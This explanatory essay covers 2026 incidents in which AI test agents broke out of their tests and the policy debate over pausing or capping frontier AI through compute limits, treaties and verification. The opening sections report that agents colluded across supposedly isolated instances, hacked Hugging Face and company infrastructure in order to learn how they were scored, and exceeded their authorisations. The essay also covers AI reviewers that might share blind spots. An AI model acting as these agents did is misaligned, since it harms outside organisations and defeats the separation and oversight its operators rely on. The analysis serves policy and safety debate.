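Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. It also found that agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure.

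METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The earliest incident was in April. Harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

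None of these models was a superintelligence, so a system can act outside the limits people set without being smarter than them in general or wanting to survive or rule. METR's account of the motive fits Omohundro's argument from goals quite closely. An agent trained to score well has a reason to learn how the scoring works, and breaking into another company's computers was a way to find out. This inference about motive is uncertain because it depends partly on reasoning that the agents wrote down themselves.

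The cooperation among agents is a problem for the 2012 proposal to compare the answers of several isolated oracles. The proposal requires people to be sure that the systems are separate, and OpenAI mistakenly believed that 1,200 systems were.

On the other hand, people did find out what the agents were doing and stopped them. But OpenAI took about a week to learn that it needed to intervene, and Anthropic took more than three months in the oldest case. Until then, both were in the position of Wiener's overseer, able to switch the machine off but unaware that they needed to. Misconfigured tests are also an ordinary fault that engineers can correct. But two of the richest AI companies had not built a secure enclosure for systems much less capable than those they plan to build next.

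### Pauses, and what happens to the compute

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

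OpenAI then published an account of what those restrictions did. In the workloads it analysed, the computing power its researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while the amount they gave to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had accounted for roughly a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model therefore does little to slow a company's research as a whole if its staff can move the hardware to something else. The move may still make the company safer if the other models are less dangerous.

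By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause that covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot during training, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

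OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour at every stage of training. This applies the reasoning of a safety case to a model's creation as well as its release, which is necessary because, as events in July showed, a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. Developers also contain and monitor models that they do not fully trust.

Some industry leaders have urged more caution than their companies have shown. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned late in 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the result. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop.

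### Fourteen days

Anthropic made the most specific commitment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to steer. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Global News reports in *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

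Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, researchers may use the model for security and safety work if the company has judged it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days.

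The rule addresses the right part of the problem, since the feedback loop depends on using each new model to build the next. In the growth model, a wait makes the speed of improvement depend on the level of capability reached some time earlier. If r is 1.5, capability is 1 until the start, and the wait is half a unit of time, capability at t = 1.9 is about 5, compared with 400 without the wait. With the wait, capability also never becomes infinite in finite time, because the speed during each waiting period depends only on levels already reached.

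The wait in that example is almost as long as the first doubling. The length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, so if that is a fair measure of capability, Anthropic's 14-day wait is only about a ninth of a doubling period. The wait that Amodei wants the law to require would be half to three-quarters of one. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. If a new one arrives every six weeks, Anthropic's researchers go without the latest model for a third of the time and can use the previous one meanwhile. A 60-day wait would always keep them at least one generation behind.

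Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether it keeps the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and which makes models more capable. It makes the same complaint about the postponed training run, whose original date no outsider had seen. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a model by more than a month, which it listed as a business risk. That disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, but not that it was long enough. The distinction between safety and capability research is the more serious weakness, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

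### Who checks the researcher

The exemption for safety work reflects a hope, which the companies share, that if AI can speed up research on capabilities, it can speed up research on alignment too. People may need that help to keep up. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also do alignment research. It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

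The main evidence that the plan could work is the weak-to-strong experiment from the previous section, in which copies of Claude working as agents far outdid two human researchers, though the agents' methods transferred unreliably. Anthropic reports that the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

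The experiment was a favourable case because the researchers had the right answers and could score each idea automatically. Much alignment research can't be scored this way. If an agent proposes a training method and claims that it will keep a future system honest, people can test the method only on the systems they have. A mistaken or deliberately misleading argument might pass the same tests as a sound one. At $22.50 an hour, agents can also produce far more proposals than people have time to examine.

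Other AI systems could do the checking. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to the company's code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on the Claude website. Three reviewers of that quality would together catch about 70% if their mistakes were independent, but three copies of the same model might all miss the same two-thirds. They are least likely to report a fault in alignment that they share with the AI researcher whose work they are checking.

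Anthropic's waiting period makes this more pressing. During those two weeks, the newest model is allowed to do safety research but no other research, so a model that people have barely examined could help to write the tests for its successors. The company could reduce the risk by giving the new model only work that can be checked independently, such as finding security flaws that an engineer can reproduce, and leaving judgements about alignment to people and older models.

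AI systems that help build their successors could become safer or more dangerous over time, depending on whether each generation leaves the next slightly better or slightly worse. Suppose a model behaves in a misaligned way once in 10,000 tasks, and each generation passes on a rate 50% higher than its own. After ten generations, the rate is about one in 170. If each generation instead reduces the rate by 20%, it falls to about one in 93,000. Favaro and Clark consider both outcomes possible, and they acknowledge that people might not manage to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

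## 2019 to December 2026: proposals to limit or halt what is built

If people can't tell whether each generation of AI systems is safer than the last, they could stop building new ones until they can tell. In 2018 Tallinn hoped that research would solve the problem, but by the end of 2026 he wanted governments to stop all training of new models.

### From research grants to a moratorium

In a 2019 Palladium interview, *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, Tallinn was sure only that governments should prepare to regulate computing power. He argued that algorithms are hard to police because outsiders can't easily see what a processor is running, but a large data centre is visible by satellite and its energy use is hard to disguise. Governments could therefore control computing power much as they control nuclear materials, though he added, "I'm not saying that we should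 regulate it right now."

At that time Tallinn's median estimate for when AGI would arrive was in the 2040s. He thought slow institutional reform could be very valuable if humanity had 50 or 70 years, but that with only ten years it would be "pretty much hopeless" to get governments up to speed.

GPT-4 made Jaan Tallinn less patient. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter gave no way to tell, before training a system, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. Tallinn told the Estonian newspaper Postimees (*Jaan Tallinn*) that GPT-4 did not yet threaten humanity, but that more money and energy might be all that separated it from a system that did. The laboratories did not pause. Tallinn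 later told Manifold that the institute had chosen six months partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention.

In a spring 2024 conversation on Manifold, Tallinn said that he was moving from supporting safety research towards "more direct action". He said that the research gave companies a better understanding of their models, which they quickly used to make the models more capable. His policy priorities were certified data centres, limits on how fast AI systems run, liability for harm, labels on AI output, committees with a veto, and a global off switch. For the switch, he suggested chips that need a steady supply of digitally signed tokens and shut down when the supply stops. He took the idea from biologists, who make some synthetic organisms dependent on a chemical that does not occur in nature.

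The institute's next big appeal, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed. These conditions make more sense than a fixed six-month pause if the aim is to solve the control problem, but the statement did not specify who would judge the consensus or which experiments companies would have to stop in the meantime.

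By April 2026 Tallinn thought AGI was probably years rather than decades away, which, by his 2019 reckoning, left governments very little time. He told Manifold that his efforts to influence legislation had made little progress with the American administration, so he was trying to create public demand for rules instead.

He made his broadest demand on the BBC in December 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. HotNews.ro's *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic* reports that he called for a moratorium on training new models because AI capabilities were contributing to their own growth. Under his proposal, people could keep using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps carefully. Asked what would happen if nobody acted to keep AI under human control, he said he expected human extinction within a few years, according to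 The Brussels Times. Hindustan Times left the "if" out of one version of the quotation, so his prediction appeared unconditional.

### What a compute limit counts

A moratorium needs a definition of training, and most proposals define it by the amount of calculation. Training a language model takes roughly

FLOP = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 50 billion parameters that trains on 3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer can do this sum before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably say in advance what the model will be able to do.

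In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues used this measure to draft a treaty for Yudkowsky's institute. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and neither was among the largest models of 2025. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody knows what scale is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

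If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $700,000. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000. The treaty would restrain more than a few giant companies, since a university department would need permission for experiments it could easily afford.

### How inspectors could check

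New chips are fairly easy to count because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Finding chips already in use is harder, so Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and data on power consumption. Power data works well for large sites. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts even without cooling, but 16 draw only about 11 kilowatts, as much as four electric kettles.

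The draft treaty would let no one keep more than sixteen of these chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they could pass the monitoring threshold in a week and reach the forbidden level in two years. A group that secretly linked many such clusters could reach the forbidden level sooner, though slow connections between them would waste some of the computing power.

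Inspectors in a monitored data centre have to tell whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues would give them continuous physical access at first, and later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the network they are training. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the declared calculation and check whether it produces the same network.

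Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the company can't forge the snapshots and has declared all its chips. Random checks would miss chips in a secret data centre.

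### How a fixed cap erodes

Even perfect inspection would not keep AI capabilities fixed under a compute limit, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the limit achieves what would have taken gᵗ times as much compute when the limit was set.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year (95% range about 1.8 to 5.3). In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. That December, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year from how quickly developers matched abilities that others had already demonstrated. He called this a quick analysis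 that might contain major mistakes.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effect of the same compute after three years | Time until a capped run matches one 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 1.7 years |

The last column matters because, by outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 100 times the treaty's limit. At a threefold yearly gain, the limit would hold back the capabilities of those runs for about four years. The authority could keep lowering the limit, but to cancel out three years of threefold gains, it would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. With sixfold gains, it would have to cut it to 4.6 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring starts under the draft treaty.

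These rates come from a period without a cap, and a cap would change them. Many ideas come from experiments that need compute. Tallinn told Palladium that a DeepMind researcher had felt AGI was at least 300 years away when each result took a week to arrive, but changed his mind as the tools got faster. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement had come from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower. However, a new model can be trained with little compute on the answers of an older and larger one, and under a moratorium that leaves existing models in use, those models could still be used for research on efficiency.

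The draft treaty therefore also bans some research, including work on better algorithms for frontier AI. This may be its most important provision, since the FLOP limit would soon become ineffective without it. It's also the hardest to enforce, because ideas for training networks more efficiently can't be detected through electricity use and are easy to share by email.

A temporary halt might also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, instead of a gradual rise. If the stock of AI chips doubled and efficiency tripled each year during a two-year moratorium, the first training run afterwards could be 4 × 9 = 36 times as effective as the last one before it. Whether the two years gained are worth this risk depends on what people learn about control in that time and on whether the halt also slows chip production.

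### What each proposal would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case for a halt to a wide readership with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding will cause human extinction. They propose international supervision of every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing more efficient methods. They also accept that states might have to bomb a data centre whose owners refused to comply.

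Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would set the limit much higher. In Keep the Future Human (2025), which Tallinn commented on in manuscript, he argues that AI systems should remain tools. He considers the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence dangerous, and would let developers build systems that lack at least one of the three. He proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ operations a second on running a system. The second cap resembles Tallinn's speed limit, which Tallinn wants because AI systems could run a million times faster than people.

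Aguirre's training cap is 1,000 times the draft treaty's. With efficiency tripling each year, a training run at the treaty's cap in a little over six years would match a run at Aguirre's cap today. The two proposals therefore differ more on how near the danger is than on where AI should end up.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. It sets no limit on what may eventually be built. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Pacing would be much easier to agree on than a ban, since no company would have to give up its goal. But it helps only if people can solve the control problem in the extra time, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that building the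 same system more slowly leads to the same outcome.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, December 2026 | Training new models | Governments |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Work towards superintelligence, and unsupervised clusters of more than eight top chips | An international authority, backed by force |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China |
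| British bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Britain, within its own jurisdiction |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a system above 10²⁰ operations a second | Governments, under an agreement that each can verify |
| Amodei | No fixed level of capability | Companies at first, then the law |

A ban in one country would do little by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not impose the pause on other countries, they would probably gain a couple of years. Britain has less AI development to stop than either country, but a British law could bind Google DeepMind's work in London and give other parliaments a text to copy.

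### What governments have agreed to

No government has adopted any of these limits. The European Union and California use compute thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively, but only to decide which developers have extra duties such as testing and reporting.

The Trump administration has mostly opposed restrictions. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The administration did, however, decide to block the release of one of Anthropic's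 most advanced models. Jaan Tallinn told the BBC that this was a step in the right direction, according to ERR's *Jaan Tallinn*.

The United States and China announced on 25 September that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither country promised to limit training. The channel could still matter, because governments that have never exchanged information about AI accidents are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

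Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed on ten principles for AI development at a summit King Charles III convened in Britain in September. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said keeping control of AI would require working with China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that "we should all be concerned" about the pace of development, but not alarmed, according to Albeu's *Anthropic investor calls for AI brakes*.

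Tallinn told Manifold that he sees four players: the AI companies, the American government, the Chinese government and everyone else. The companies have little freedom because they must keep releasing better models to attract money. The American government is the most powerful but gets much of its economic advantage from those companies. The rest of the world has most of the people and resources, but in his view it is not paying enough attention. He would like it to be as alert to AI as Denmark was to the American threat to annex Greenland.

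### Would rivals stop?

Many people's first objection to a halt is that China, or some other rival, would carry on. An example shows when this objection is right. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race to superintelligence or stop. Winning is worth 10 to a government and losing is worth -10. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster worth -100 to each of them. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

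If the rival races, a government that stops expects −10(1 − p) − 100p, while one that races expects −100p. Racing is better for any p below 1, because the rival creates the danger anyway. If the rival stops, racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p and stopping is worth 0, so stopping is better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

A government that takes the danger seriously has good reason to stop only if it's confident that its rival has stopped too. This explains why one company or country can't do much alone and why so much of the draft treaty concerns verification. It also fits Tallinn's view that the main thing missing is respect for what AI could become, because a government that thinks p is 1% will race no matter what inspectors can prove.

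Tallinn offers two precedents for restraining a technology. Companies could probably have made money from cloning people, but none did. In the 1930s and 1940s some physicists despaired of controlling nuclear weapons, but a lot of deliberate work then kept them from spreading widely. Cloning is the weaker precedent because it gives a country no military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a closer one, but nine countries now have them. The world has survived that, but it might not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence.

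Chinese officials say they are open to international coordination, but Tallinn says he can't tell what they actually intend. Steve Hsu, who had just met AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, found them less preoccupied with AGI than Americans are. He expected that once China's leaders believed in the danger, their government could restrain its companies more easily than the American government could.

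### Who would hold the power, and who would profit

An authority able to stop superintelligence would itself be very powerful. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could change the thresholds. Inspectors would watch the world's data centres, and police would look for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, might leak sensitive information, and would give up the American lead and some benefits of better AI. They reply that the present course also carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controls very capable AI could use it for surveillance and repression. Tallinn likes to quote a friend who says that a group small enough to fit in an elevator will decide the world's future.

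That reply is more convincing for limits on chips than for limits on research. Counting large clusters of specialised processors intrudes on very few people, and governments already do similar inspections at nuclear plants. Policing research means deciding which mathematics people may publish. A government could easily abuse that power, and would be under pressure to use it more each year as the compute limit became less effective.

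ERR reports that some critics also see the industry's appeals for rules as an attempt by large developers to protect their market position. A moratorium that leaves existing models in use would help today's leading companies in one way, because no newcomer could train a better model. Tallinn owns part of one of those companies, so the suspicion applies to him as well. But investors value these companies largely for what their future models might earn, and a halt would remove that prospect.

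How much a rule favours large firms depends on its design. Aguirre's training cap corresponds to a run costing about $700 million at the prices used above, so it would restrict only the richest developers. The draft treaty's cap would restrict almost everyone equally. The treaty's approval process for training runs costing $7,000 or more is the part most likely to favour large firms, because they can afford lawyers.

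### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption behind all these proposals that the danger of an AI system depends on its intelligence. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that it depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world. An AI system gets most of its power from people who connect it to bank accounts, weapons or factories, so people can keep control by deciding what to connect it to. Narayanan and Kapoor list familiar tools for this, such as audits, restricted access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

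Narayanan and Kapoor also expect these decisions to come slowly. Hospitals and banks won't hand important work to a system until it has proved reliable, so the effects of AI should spread over decades, as those of electricity did. They consider attempts to stop the spread of AI both futile and harmful. If only a few organisations have powerful AI, a single theft or failure could overwhelm a world that has built no defences. They would rather make societies resilient, for instance by fixing software, protecting whistleblowers and tightening controls on the materials needed for biological weapons.

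Limits on compute weaken as dangerous systems take less compute to build, which supports the case for building defences. If the compute needed falls 27-fold in three years, the defences will eventually have to work. Building them also does not require the United States and China to trust each other, and most of the measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

Supporters of a halt answer that people may not get to decide how much power a system has, and they can cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the agents never got control of anything that people could not take back. The two sides disagree about whether a much more capable system would still depend on people to grant it access. Limits on power can work if it would, but if it could talk, trade or hack its way to what it needs, those limits would hold only if people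 could outwit it.

Competition also weakens the case for gradual adoption. AI companies gave their agents wide access to their own code and research within a couple of years, well before anyone had shown the agents were reliable. A bank may be more careful than an AI company, but a system would help to build its successor inside the AI company.

Limits on training have to hold only where somebody can train a frontier model, which in 2026 means a small number of data centres, rather than in the millions of organisations where limits on AI's power would apply. This is the best practical argument for limiting compute soon, because the number of such places will grow as training gets cheaper.
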